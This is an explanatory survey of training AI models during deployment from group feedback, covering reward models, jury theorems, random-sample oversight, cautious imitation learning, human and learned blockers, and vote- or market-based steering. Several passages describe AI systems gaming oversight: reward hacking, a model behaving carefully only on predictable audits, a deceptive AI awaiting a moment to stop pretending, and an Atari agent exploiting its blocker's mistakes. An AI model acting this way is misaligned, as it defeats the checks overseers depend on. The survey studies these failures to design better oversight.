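# Groups of people training an AI model while it is in use

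## How people can train a model that is already in use

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that its behaviour depends on. Most systems finish training before the public can use them, but some keep changing during deployment, while people are using them for real work. These changes come from what people do around the system. For example, a remote operator may take over a robot that has got stuck, a customer may give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, or thousands of programmers may accept some of their code editor's suggestions and ignore the rest. Any of these actions becomes a training signal once somebody uses it to change the model.

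The people may be paid staff, volunteers, or customers who do not realise that they are training the model. There are usually many of them, and they disagree, but they share one model. Training it therefore requires a way to turn clicks and corrections into changes to the weights. It also requires a way to combine many people's judgements into a single sound one, which is an older problem.

### From a line to a loop

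Developers usually gather examples, pay people to label or rate them, train the model, test it, freeze the weights and then release it. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop*, point out that this sequence makes no use of what users could tell the developers afterwards. The product improves only when the company repeats the whole sequence. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an article from the company behind the code editor Cursor, says that most providers of large language models release a new model only every few months.

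Training during deployment is a repeating cycle. The model acts, for example by writing a reply, moving a robot arm or proposing an edit, and people respond. Software records each response along with the situation and the action, since a thumbs-down is useless without the answer it refers to. A training program uses these records to adjust the model's weights and saves the result as a checkpoint, a stored version of the model that can go into service. Somebody tests the checkpoint and, if it passes, replaces the old version with it. People then respond to the new version.

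*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes one full training cycle for Composer, a coding model in the same editor. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts the users' responses into numerical scores. It then computes new weights, tests the new version to catch anything that has got worse, and releases it if the results are good. Cursor says the full cycle takes about five hours.

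A system can also improve with feedback without going through this loop. If a user tells a chatbot that its last answer was too long, the next one will probably be shorter, but only because the complaint is now part of its context, the text the model reads before it replies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the improvement disappears when the feedback is removed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a longer-lasting method, in which an agent gets a verdict after each task and saves lessons in a memory for later tasks, while its weights stay unchanged.

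The two routes can be combined. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), small models played two text games without being told the rules. A model first wrote notes on its past games and played with the notes in its context. Its success rate rose, then levelled off as the notes filled the available space. The researchers then trained the model to behave without the notes as it had behaved with them, and the retrained version did better than the version that still used the notes. The feedback came from the games' own messages and no human rated anything, so the experiment is evidence about moving lessons from context into weights but does not show whether people give good lessons.

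### What people give, and what training does with it

The most informative feedback a person can give a model is the right action. Suppose a driver sees their self-steering car drifting towards the kerb and grabs the wheel. This is an intervention, in which a human operator takes over from a system or overrides it. It is also a demonstration, because the driver's steering over the next few seconds shows what a competent driver does at that spot. Demonstrations suit imitation learning, which trains a model to do what a human did in the same situation. If the model assigns probabilities to its possible actions, training usually reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's choice. The penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9.

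A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is explicit feedback, meaning a deliberate judgement, but it doesn't show what a better reply would have been. Ratings therefore suit reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model to choose actions that earn a higher numerical reward. In RL, the rule that chooses an action in each situation is called the "policy", and here the policy is the model itself. The model tries actions, people's responses determine the rewards, and training makes the actions with high rewards more likely.

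Implicit feedback is what the developers infer from a user's next action. When Cursor's editor suggests a change, for example, a programmer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. The developers also use these signals for RL, with a higher reward for an accepted suggestion than for an ignored one. The signals are plentiful and take no extra effort from the user, which matters because most people never use a rating button. But they are hard to interpret, because the programmer may have ignored a suggestion because it was wrong or because she was interrupted.

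In practice, developers can use the same kind of feedback with different training methods. They can train the model to imitate the outputs that people approved of, and *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, lists several teams that did. This method discards the rejected outputs and whatever the model could have learned from them. The survey cites one direct comparison, in which RL led to replies that people preferred more often and that broke the developers' rules less often than imitation of approved dialogues did. Overall, though, it concludes that the gains seem to come mostly from the feedback itself, whichever method the developers use.

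RL needs far more scores than people are willing to give. A common solution is to train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements so that it can predict how people would score an output. Often people judge by comparing two replies. The reward model gives replies A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and estimates the chance that a person prefers A as σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the estimate is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the estimates fit the choices people made. According to work that *Bridging the Gap* cites, reward models trained on fewer than 1,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

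A reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a policy trained hard against it can produce outputs that score well but that people dislike. This is one form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A standard precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

### How soon the model changes

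In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish systems that update as soon as they receive feedback from systems that collect feedback, filter and combine it, and then retrain in a batch. (They call only the first kind "online", but in the wider sense online learning includes both, since it covers any training that continues during deployment on data the deployment produces.) Immediate updating suits conversation, where the latest remark may matter most, but it also lets a prank by one customer affect the reply to the next. Wang and colleagues consider batch retraining safer because user feedback can mislead, and batching gives people a chance to discard bad feedback before the model trains on it.

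Periodic updates can be fast, as the five-hour circuit shows, and there is a technical reason to make them so. Data is on-policy when it was produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. Suppose a model has been proposing long edits that users reject, and an update makes it propose short ones. The earlier rejections don't show whether users like the short edits, and the only way to find out is to release the new version and see how users respond. The RL method that Jain describes is valid only for actions sampled from the current policy, and Jackson and colleagues add that stale data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Imitation learning depends less on fresh data. The driver's correction at the kerb stays correct whichever version was steering, though it is most useful if the current version still gets into similar situations.

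### What a group adds

Suppose five people check whether an answer is correct. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that exactly four are right is about 41%, and the chance that exactly three are right is about 20%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for one person.

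The general result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two premises. The first is competence, which means that each voter must be right more than half the time. If voters are right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, five people who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 32% of the time. The second premise is that the voters' errors are independent, which is mostly not true of real groups.

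Nature Asia, summarising work by Drazen Prelec and colleagues, reports that most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. The voters did not copy each other. They all knew that Philadelphia is big and famous, and they drew the same conclusion. If five judges share a mistaken belief, their five votes carry no more information than one. A secret ballot does not prevent this, because people who never speak to each other have still read the same evidence and learned the same concepts.

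Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose each judge in the example is still right 80% of the time overall, but one question in ten rests on a misconception they all share. The majority of five is then right about 89% of the time instead of 94%, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 90%.

Statisticians express the information lost when judges' votes are correlated as an effective number of judges. If the votes of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reported an average correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A thousand judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. The formula also applies to human raters, though they may well be more varied.

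Annotators' independence depends partly on how their work is organised. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared two ways of using several people to mark objects in aerial and satellite images. Either annotators worked separately and the majority decided, or one annotator did the work and others checked it in turn. Annotators who worked separately made 3% fewer false markings when locating objects and 12% fewer when tracing outlines. But they missed just as many objects, probably because an object that is hard for one person to see is hard for everyone, as in the Philadelphia example.

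Prelec's group has a remedy for some of these cases. Each voter also predicts how the others will vote, and the winner is the answer that is more popular than predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that this can recover the truth even when most voters are wrong, because the few who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also expect to be outvoted. However, the method requires two answers from each voter, and a thumbs-up button collects only one.

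### Quality, bias and oversight

Poor feedback does more harm in a training loop than in a survey, because the model goes on to act on it. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had a small language model shop in a simulated store by day and retrained it each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. When the judge used the true outcome, the average score on a fixed exam rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the judge read only the simulated shopper's reaction, three of the five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. The cause in each was one to three accepted attempts in which the model had bought nothing and the shopper had thanked it warmly for trying.

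A stricter judge, which first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict, kept four out of five runs close to the best possible performance for two weeks. But it accepted so few training examples that those runs got worse over the following weeks. In a customer-service test where the customer could not see whether the agent had done the job, 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures that had received a polite response. The models were tiny by commercial standards and the users were simulated by software, so these rates will not carry over to a real product. The customer-service finding probably will in some form, because a user's reaction cannot contain information the user never had.

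Bias depends on who takes part and how the system counts their judgements. *Bridging the Gap* cites evidence that people of different political and demographic backgrounds disagree about which texts are toxic, and that people who train a learning agent give much more praise than criticism. The model also depends on aggregation, the rule that combines many people's judgements into one signal. Counting every click equally gives someone who rates a hundred answers a hundred times the weight of someone who rates one. Giving each person one vote produces a different model, and so does a rule like the one used by Community Notes, X's fact-checking scheme, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Developers can also pick at random which decisions people review, so that the loudest complaints don't determine what gets reviewed.

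The people giving feedback and the updates to the model need separate checks, because honest feedback can still produce a bad checkpoint. Kongsilp's exam recorded the collapse the next morning, but it was meant only to measure the model. The damaged version still went into use, and the three runs never recovered. Cursor runs its tests before release, so they can stop a bad update, at least if someone thought to test for the fault.

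## Labelling a random sample of a system's decisions

A company usually can't afford to have people check all of its model's decisions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed having them check a random sample, an approach he calls counterfactual oversight. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a Future of Life Institute page, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 to study it.

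Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the basic mechanism, using the example of a system that buys and sells assets. Each time the system needs a human opinion, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time. If it gets heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives a verdict, possibly long after the trade. Otherwise, nobody is consulted. In both cases, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. The few verdicts people give are used to train the predictor, so in a neural network they would change the weights.

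Because the system doesn't wait for the reviewer's answer, a reviewer can spend an hour on a decision that took the machine a second, and one person can review decisions from many machines. Christiano says that any group of humans could fill the role, even a whole democracy, and a jury could do these spot checks too.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he restates the idea in ordinary machine learning terms, as labelling a random subset of a deployed system's decisions and continuing to train on those labels. He thinks this is close to what sensible developers would do anyway. His addition is that the subset is chosen after the system has made its decisions.

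A trading model trained on last year's calm market may fail in this year's panic, or it may have learned a coincidence in the old data that no longer holds. Labels from live decisions reflect the conditions the model now faces, and choosing those decisions at random makes them a fair sample of all the others. But if reviewers always checked every hundredth trade, a model could learn to be careful only on those trades, and its scores would look excellent. If it can't predict which trades will be drawn, it can't treat them differently, so its performance on them is a fair estimate of its overall performance.

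The guarantee covers only the match between the two sets of decisions. If a reviewer cannot recognise a bad trade, they will label it wrongly, and the model will learn that the trade was fine. Rare mistakes are also a problem.

### What a 1% sample catches

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, of which one in 1,000 is bad, and people label a random 1% of them, or 1,000 decisions. Each of the roughly 100 bad decisions has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all of them are left out is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the reviewers see nothing wrong and the training data contains no example of the fault. After 1,000,000 decisions, the chance is below 0.005%, but by then the system has made about 1,000 bad decisions.

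When reviewers label a random 1% of decisions, on average 99 bad decisions go through before they see one. Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* points out that this weakens mathematical guarantees about learning. A proof that a learner will make at most ten mistakes counts only the mistakes it gets feedback on, so the learner can make about 1,000 bad decisions within that limit.

Labelling 10% of decisions would bring the average down to ten bad decisions for each one caught. This would give an earlier warning, but each catch would still take about 1,000 labels, because one labelled decision in 1,000 is bad whatever the rate. At the 0.001% rate, about 100,000 bad decisions would happen for each one caught. Christiano had in mind a system that already understands people well. If it has heard its overseer ask someone to be careful with some boxes, it can predict an objection to dropping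 them without a large set of labelled accidents. He accepts that a weaker system might have to consult people regularly.

Random checks can also miss a single error that makes the final answer wrong. In one of Christiano's examples, a system answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To test the answer, a program asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, checks that the three answers are consistent, picks one half at random and repeats the process until it reaches a claim about a single number, which a person checks by hand. If the system wrongly classifies 1 as prime but is right about every other number, its answers are all consistent and its final answer is wrong. The check misses the error 7,999 times out of 8,000, because the random path ends at some other number.

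A developer can improve on random sampling by choosing the most informative decisions to label, which machine learning researchers call active learning. *Active learning for opaque predictors* poses the open problem of finding situations that would expose a bad predictor, and getting feedback on one of them after as few decisions as possible. *Efficient feedback* adds another reason to limit labelling, which is that a new model needs fresh scores for the same reason that RL needs on-policy data. However, targeted choices are more predictable than random ones, and the chosen cases are no longer a fair sample. A developer who wants the benefits of both methods has to label some decisions chosen purely at random.

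### Errors that nobody can undo

Labels that arrive after a decision has taken effect can improve only later decisions. A thousand clumsy product recommendations may be tolerable in the meantime, but a thousand fatal drug doses are not, and neither is a single decision that destroys a power station.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* accepts this limit and uses it to define the cases that continual training can handle. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. Let *m* be the most that one decision can change the total outcome, *k* the number of decisions made before a retrained version can take over, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a model that behaves as intended throughout, to grow no faster than *mk*√*T*. If *k* is 1, and ignoring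 a constant factor, the maximum loss is 100*m* over 10,000 decisions and 1,000*m* over 1,000,000, so it grows tenfold when the number of decisions grows a hundredfold.

For Cursor's five-hour training cycle, *k* would be the number of suggestions the editor makes in five hours, which is large, but each suggestion matters little. If a single decision could bankrupt the company, *m* would be the value of the whole company and the bound would be useless. The standard proof also applies only to convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but does not prove it. His argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, which no group of raters can supply.

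Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world in which no single decision does much harm, but a thousand small changes that people don't understand make things worse. A random sample would help little there, because reviewers would see each change separately and find nothing wrong with it.

Some errors must not happen even once, so *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes labelling them before the system is used in the real world. A second model simulates the environment and creates situations meant to cause a catastrophe, and a judge reviews the transcript. Transcripts that show a catastrophe are added to the training data with a reward of −1. The system is deployed only after it gets through a set number of these simulations in a row without a catastrophe. The method depends on how well the search finds dangerous situations, and a powerful system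 might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. Christiano doubted that the method could work alone.

In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argues that even a system that responded perfectly to a perfect training signal could fail disastrously later, when the stakes were high. Continual feedback would come too late in such a case, because people may not get the chance to label another decision after the first bad one.

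### A learner that asks before it acts

The alternative is to get human help before a doubtful action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an imitator that does this and prove limits on what can go wrong. Earlier theory assumed that the world restarts after a failure, as if a self-driving program got a new car after every crash, but theirs does not. The imitator never leaves training completely, but it asks the human demonstrator for help less and less often.

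The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a probability that each is the true one. Each model assigns probabilities to the demonstrator's next action. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the models that predicted the action well and lower that of the others. Human feedback therefore updates the probabilities of the models, as the design has no neural network weights to adjust.

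At each step the imitator ranks all the models by probability and selects a set of top models. A model is selected if its probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The number *α* is a caution setting, and a smaller value keeps more models. For each possible action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it.

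Suppose two models remain in the set. One gives the demonstrator a 70% chance of braking and a 30% chance of driving on, and the other gives 50% for each. The imitator takes each action on its own with the lowest probability that either model gives it, so it brakes with probability 50% and drives on with probability 30%. It hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining 20% probability. This query probability is *θ* = 1 − Σ min *π*(*a*), where the minimum is over the top models *π* and the sum is over the actions *a*, and it is larger when the models disagree more.

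If the true demonstrator is in the top set, the lowest value can't be higher than the demonstrator's probability. The imitator therefore never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would, and it never takes one that the demonstrator would always avoid. Including the queries, the overall probability of any action is at most (1 + *θ*) times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

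Cohen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about whole sequences of events. Let *w* be the starting probability of the true demonstrator model and |*A*| the number of possible actions, and define *s* = |*A*|*α*⁻³(24/*w* + 12). They show that:

- The expected total of *θ*³ over all time is at most *s*. Queries may never stop entirely, but their probability falls towards zero.
- The true demonstrator stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − *α*/*w*.
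- Suppose a bad event would happen within *t* steps with probability *p* if the demonstrator always acted. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true demonstrator stays in the top set, is at most *t*²*s* / (27*W*(*z*)³). Here *z* = ⅓(*t*²*s*/*p*)^(1/3), and *W*(*z*) is the number that satisfies *W*e^*W* = *z*.

As *p* shrinks towards zero, *W* grows roughly logarithmically, so the bound also shrinks, but slowly. The bound therefore limits how likely the imitator is to cause an event that the demonstrator would almost never have caused.

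The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The true demonstrator must be one of the models on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call realizability, and *α* must be smaller than that model's starting probability. The world must react to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the demonstrator's behaviour must not depend on which earlier actions were the imitator's. The setup also takes for granted that the demonstrator is available whenever the imitator asks, and that the action can wait for a response.

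In a toy example, an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She answers partly at random because the clients like variety. The imitator considers about half a million models of how she answers. A client leaves if the choices become clearly inconsistent with their taste. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Most steps involve no request from a client, so the imitator asked for help about once for every 25 requests.

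The formula gives a much worse figure than the experiment. If all the models start out equally likely, *s* is more than 10⁵⁰ for this example, although a run has only 32,768 steps, so the bound on bad events rules out nothing of practical interest. The theorem proves that a cautious imitator of this kind can exist in a world without restarts, but an engineer can't use it to work out how many queries to plan for. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound worsens with the fourth power of 1/*w*, and that in many real settings no list will contain the true demonstrator.

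The list can contain every computer program that predicts a demonstrator within a time limit proportional to the length of the input, with shorter programs given higher starting probabilities. The time limit makes the imitator computable in principle, because its calculation always finishes. But the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length, so checking them all is infeasible for anything as complicated as a person. The travel agency's calculation is manageable because each model is a combination of 12 simple features that the program can update separately.

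A system may also ask for help at a bad moment. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a similar system, which consults a human when its predictors disagree. It suggests looking ahead for questions on which the predictors are likely to disagree, so that people could answer some of them before the situation becomes urgent.

### A human who blocks disasters

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested a more direct form of protection on an agent learning to play Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. The software substituted a safe action and penalised the agent, which changed the agent's weights through reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained a second model, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. After about four and a half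 hours, the person left and the blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also stopped an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

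In a comparison run, agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked their actions, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this appears to happen because the agents forget. As an agent gets better at avoiding the forbidden area, it stops seeing examples of it, and later training overwrites what it learned. One trained agent's probability of making a forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and 30%. A fault that people have corrected can therefore return in any system that continues to learn during deployment.

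Road Runner was harder. Dying at a particular moment makes the player repeat part of the first level, which can earn more points than going on to the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner to wait for the Coyote, probably because the blocker had seen few examples from that part of the screen. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels for 20,000 frames and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, 50 times lower than without oversight. In seeking reward, the agent had found mistakes in the blocker, some of which came from human labelling errors.

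The labour needed rises quickly when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time a person needs per observation by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to learn from. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, so that only one observation in 100,000 showed one, the total would be 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimate at least a year. Labelling a random 1% of observations would reduce the hours, but collecting 120 examples would mean letting about 12,000 catastrophes happen.

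The games were simulations, and a person could always prevent the catastrophe at the last moment, which isn't true of many real accidents. The researchers suggested calling on the human only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory, provided that the rule for calling never misses a new danger. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later proved that in general any algorithm must either ask its mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But they also show that if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that a standard algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent that can ask for help can learn it when mistakes are fatal, and its rate of asking falls towards zero.

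*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings and who can apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones. This answers the objection from irreversible errors in theory, but only if the agent can recognise when it doesn't know what to do and the mentor does know.

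### When the demonstrator is a group

Cohen's proof assumes one demonstrator, but a real service would have a rota of operators, or thousands of users, who disagree and come and go. The proof covers some of this because it allows the demonstrator's behaviour to be random and to depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, if a randomly chosen employee answers each query, the whole staff counts as one demonstrator whose choices vary.

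However, the guarantee then preserves the group's behaviour, including that of its worst members. If one operator in 100 would take a dangerous shortcut, the group takes it 1% of the time, and the imitator may do so about as often. Disagreement between people also doesn't make the imitator ask for help. It asks when its top models differ in their predictions of what people would do. If every top model predicts that half the operators would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the lowest probabilities add up to 100%. *θ* is then zero and the imitator chooses a side at random, so somebody still has to decide which side is right.

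Random labelling poses a different difficulty for groups, because good decisions vastly outnumber bad ones. In the earlier example, about one of the 1,000 labelled decisions is bad. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a single reviewer would wrongly mark about 200 good decisions as bad. A majority vote of five independent reviewers would be right about 94% of the time, but it would still wrongly mark about 58 good decisions as bad and would require 5,000 judgements. Most of the examples labelled "bad" would then teach the model to avoid something harmless.

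If people can block the system's actions, the developers also need to decide how many objections should stop one. Suppose each of five people independently misses 20% of catastrophes and wrongly objects to 5% of safe actions. If one objection is enough, the group misses only about 0.03% of catastrophes but blocks about 23% of safe actions. If a majority must object, the group blocks only about 0.1% of safe actions but misses nearly 6% of catastrophes. A single veto therefore suits a nuclear plant better than a chatbot. Neither rule helps much if all five people overlook the same things.

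A change in the group is harder to detect than a disagreement within it. Suppose a company replaces its operators or gives them new instructions, and none of the imitator's models allowed for that. The top models still agree about what the operators used to do, so the imitator keeps copying the old behaviour without querying anyone. This is a failure of realizability, which the theorem does not cover. Counterfactual oversight would eventually reveal the change, because people keep labelling the same share of decisions however confident the system is. A developer could therefore add a small, fixed rate of random queries to an imitator that otherwise queries only when its top models disagree. At a rate of 1%, the imitator would make about 100 decisions that the current operators disagreed with, on average, before they got to correct one.

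## Proposals to steer a system by vote, market or jury

Random queries keep a model in contact with its overseers, but somebody still has to choose the overseers and combine their answers. Several proposals give that job to large groups. They range from a short forum post to a funding scheme that uses real money.

### Goals with deadlines and approvals without end

Prometheus (2023) argues in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Using Consensus Mechanisms as an approach to Alignment* that people need a way to agree on what they want as well as a way to make an AI provide it. The proposal borrows from futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's idea that people should vote on goals and bet on which policies will achieve them.

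Prometheus proposes a scheme in which a worldwide group sets goals with end dates, such as cutting malaria by a certain percentage. An identity system such as Worldcoin, which aims to give each living person one account, would verify the members. Another group would predict which policies will meet the goals and whether people will approve of those policies afterwards. The approval votes would begin within minutes and become less frequent, with later votes after a year, ten years and a hundred years. An AI would train continuously on this data. The votes would continue forever so that a deceptive AI never reaches a point where it can safely stop pretending.

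Suppose the group wants 20% less malaria in five years, and the predictors expect people to approve of handing out bed nets. Somebody hands out the nets, people vote on the result at each interval, and a training program adjusts the AI's weights so that it forecasts those votes more accurately. Prometheus does not explain how the group chooses between rival goals or how a forecast becomes a decision to act. It also leaves open who acts, which it calls the critical part, and suggests either people or many AI agents that keep each other in check.

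The slow votes are also a problem. If developers released a new version of the AI every week, about 520 versions would go into service before the results of the first ten-year vote came in. The feedback delay *k* in Christiano's bound for low-stakes decisions would then cover ten years of decisions. The early votes arrive in time to be useful, but they reflect first impressions.

Prometheus calls the approach "kind of awful", but says most current approaches are too. Prometheus worries most that the AI would pursue some easier substitute for approval, but hopes that constant new votes would correct this. The AI might also merely imitate human forecasters, and people might gradually lose the ability to judge what they are approving. Prometheus suggests a small trial with play money, mainly to find out how the idea fails.

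The post has no comments. A reader commenting on another post by Prometheus, *Slaying the hydra toward a new game board for AI*, objected that a market could not fairly judge which AI safety methods will work, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings if they all failed.

### A jury that scores competing models

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes his approach as "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". People make a small number of careful judgements, which are used to select or adjust AI systems that make many decisions. Deep Funding uses this approach to divide money between open-source software projects. Buterin put up a $200,000 prize pool for it, according to *Deepfunding jury analysis* (2025).

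Expert jurors compare only a small sample of project pairs, because even 98 projects make 4,753 pairs, too many to judge. For each pair, a juror decides which project is worth more to Ethereum and by what factor. Contestants build models that give every project a share of the money. A program can then divide one project's share by the other's and compare the result with the juror's factor. If a juror thinks project A is worth four times as much as project B, and a model gives A 2% and B 1%, the model is off by a factor of two. The model with the smallest error wins, and its shares apply even to projects that no juror has looked at.

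*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' post on the forum of the open-source software funder Gitcoin, describes a trial from late 2025. Jurors made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects, 30 contestants entered, and the winner's shares determined the split of funds. In a parallel prediction market, traders bet more than $10,000 on the jurors' verdicts. Of the ten model builders who received a trading subsidy, five made a profit and three made a small loss.

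These results suggest that some models can predict a jury's judgments, but they don't show that the jury valued the projects correctly. In his notes *Deep Funding*, David Gasquez objects that nobody evaluates the final shares, and he asks for falsifiable claims about the scheme. He also asks why the organisers don't pay projects directly from the jurors' comparisons.

The next round had $350,000 to distribute, and market prices set each project's share. If the market gives a project 10%, the project receives $35,000. A separate market estimates what share of the project's value comes from its own work rather than from other software it relies on. If the estimate is 80%, the project keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000 to that software.

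A committee decides whether to accept each juror's verdict, and accepted verdicts help determine which model wins or which traders profit. The organisers also released 407 of the trial's comparisons for training and public testing, and contestants could use those to change their models' weights. Deep Funding itself does not retrain any models, because contestants upload only a list of shares and keep the model. The organisers would like builders to submit reusable bots instead, which would give the organisers a model to update between rounds.

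### Who turns up, and who counts

Jurors often disagree. In *Deepfunding jury analysis*, two jurors who judged the same pair of core Ethereum projects picked the same winner 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For a more varied set of projects, they agreed 89% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and jurors err independently, these rates imply that a juror is right about 75% of the time on the core projects and 94% on the varied ones. The samples were small, with 60 and 28 pairs respectively.

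Allan Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes the jury app he built after finding further problems in the trial data. The jurors' median estimate made the better project five times as valuable as the other, but the shares of money that best fitted all their verdicts implied a median factor of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other verdicts, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money, a result the juror had no way to see.

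Turnout was low too. The trial took about nine months to recruit some 45 jurors, largely through personal contact. Niemerg opened his app to the public in December 2025, and Buterin promoted it. About 50 people logged in over the next three months, and roughly 20 finished. Niemerg concluded that lack of motivation was the main obstacle. He proposes withholding money from each of the 98 projects until somebody associated with it has completed the evaluation.

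That rule would produce nearly five times as many jurors, but they would be the people with the most to gain. Niemerg replies that they know their projects best and that those who benefit should contribute. The winning model from the trial also helped to select the projects for this round, so under Niemerg's rule a model would partly determine who sits on the jury that scores its successors.

Anyone with an Ethereum Name Service name can already act as a juror, but a committee of three decides which verdicts count. Two of its members come from the Dev Tools Guild, an association whose projects were in the trial and advanced to the next round. The organisers call the committee a stopgap, acknowledge that it holds significant power, and have asked for suggestions on its design.

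The organisers argue that cheating costs money. Suppose a project buys tokens in the originality market until the price implies that 100% of its value is its own work, and the jurors later settle on 80%. Tokens bought for a dollar then pay out 80 cents, and traders who bet against the project profit. This defence only works if the jurors are honest. A project that bribes jurors changes the settlement itself, and traders who expect the bribe to work will bet the same way. When the organisers had about 200 comparisons between the main projects, a juror who completed the required ten comparisons supplied 5% of the total. The committee would have to spot the bribed verdicts.

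Identity checks in Prometheus's scheme could stop people from voting twice but not from selling their votes. Prometheus predicts that a wide network would make the AI harder for any one party to seize, but does not describe how the scheme would resist an organised attempt.

Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik backs Gitcoin Deep Funding after GG23 challenge win* reports that Buterin praised Deep Funding for rewarding merit and preserving human agency, but thought it relied on too much social agreement, since a large community must first be willing to put its money into a single mechanism.

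### People pulling towards one answer

Deep Funding's jurors judge separately, whereas people using UNU answer questions together in real time, like a swarm of animals. Rosenberg (2016) introduced this online platform in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence, a Human-in-the-Loop Approach to A.I*. Each participant pulls a shared marker on the screen towards one of several answers. Participants see the marker move as others pull, and can keep or change their choice until the group settles.

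*Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on groups of AI models, describes a test in which a swarm of 75 sports fans predicted the results of college football games against the spread, a handicap that bookmakers set to make the two sides roughly equal bets. The swarm was right 70% of the time, while individual fans and expert analysts were right 50% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of games, because random guessing would do at least as well as the swarm about 6% of the time over 20 games but almost never over 100.

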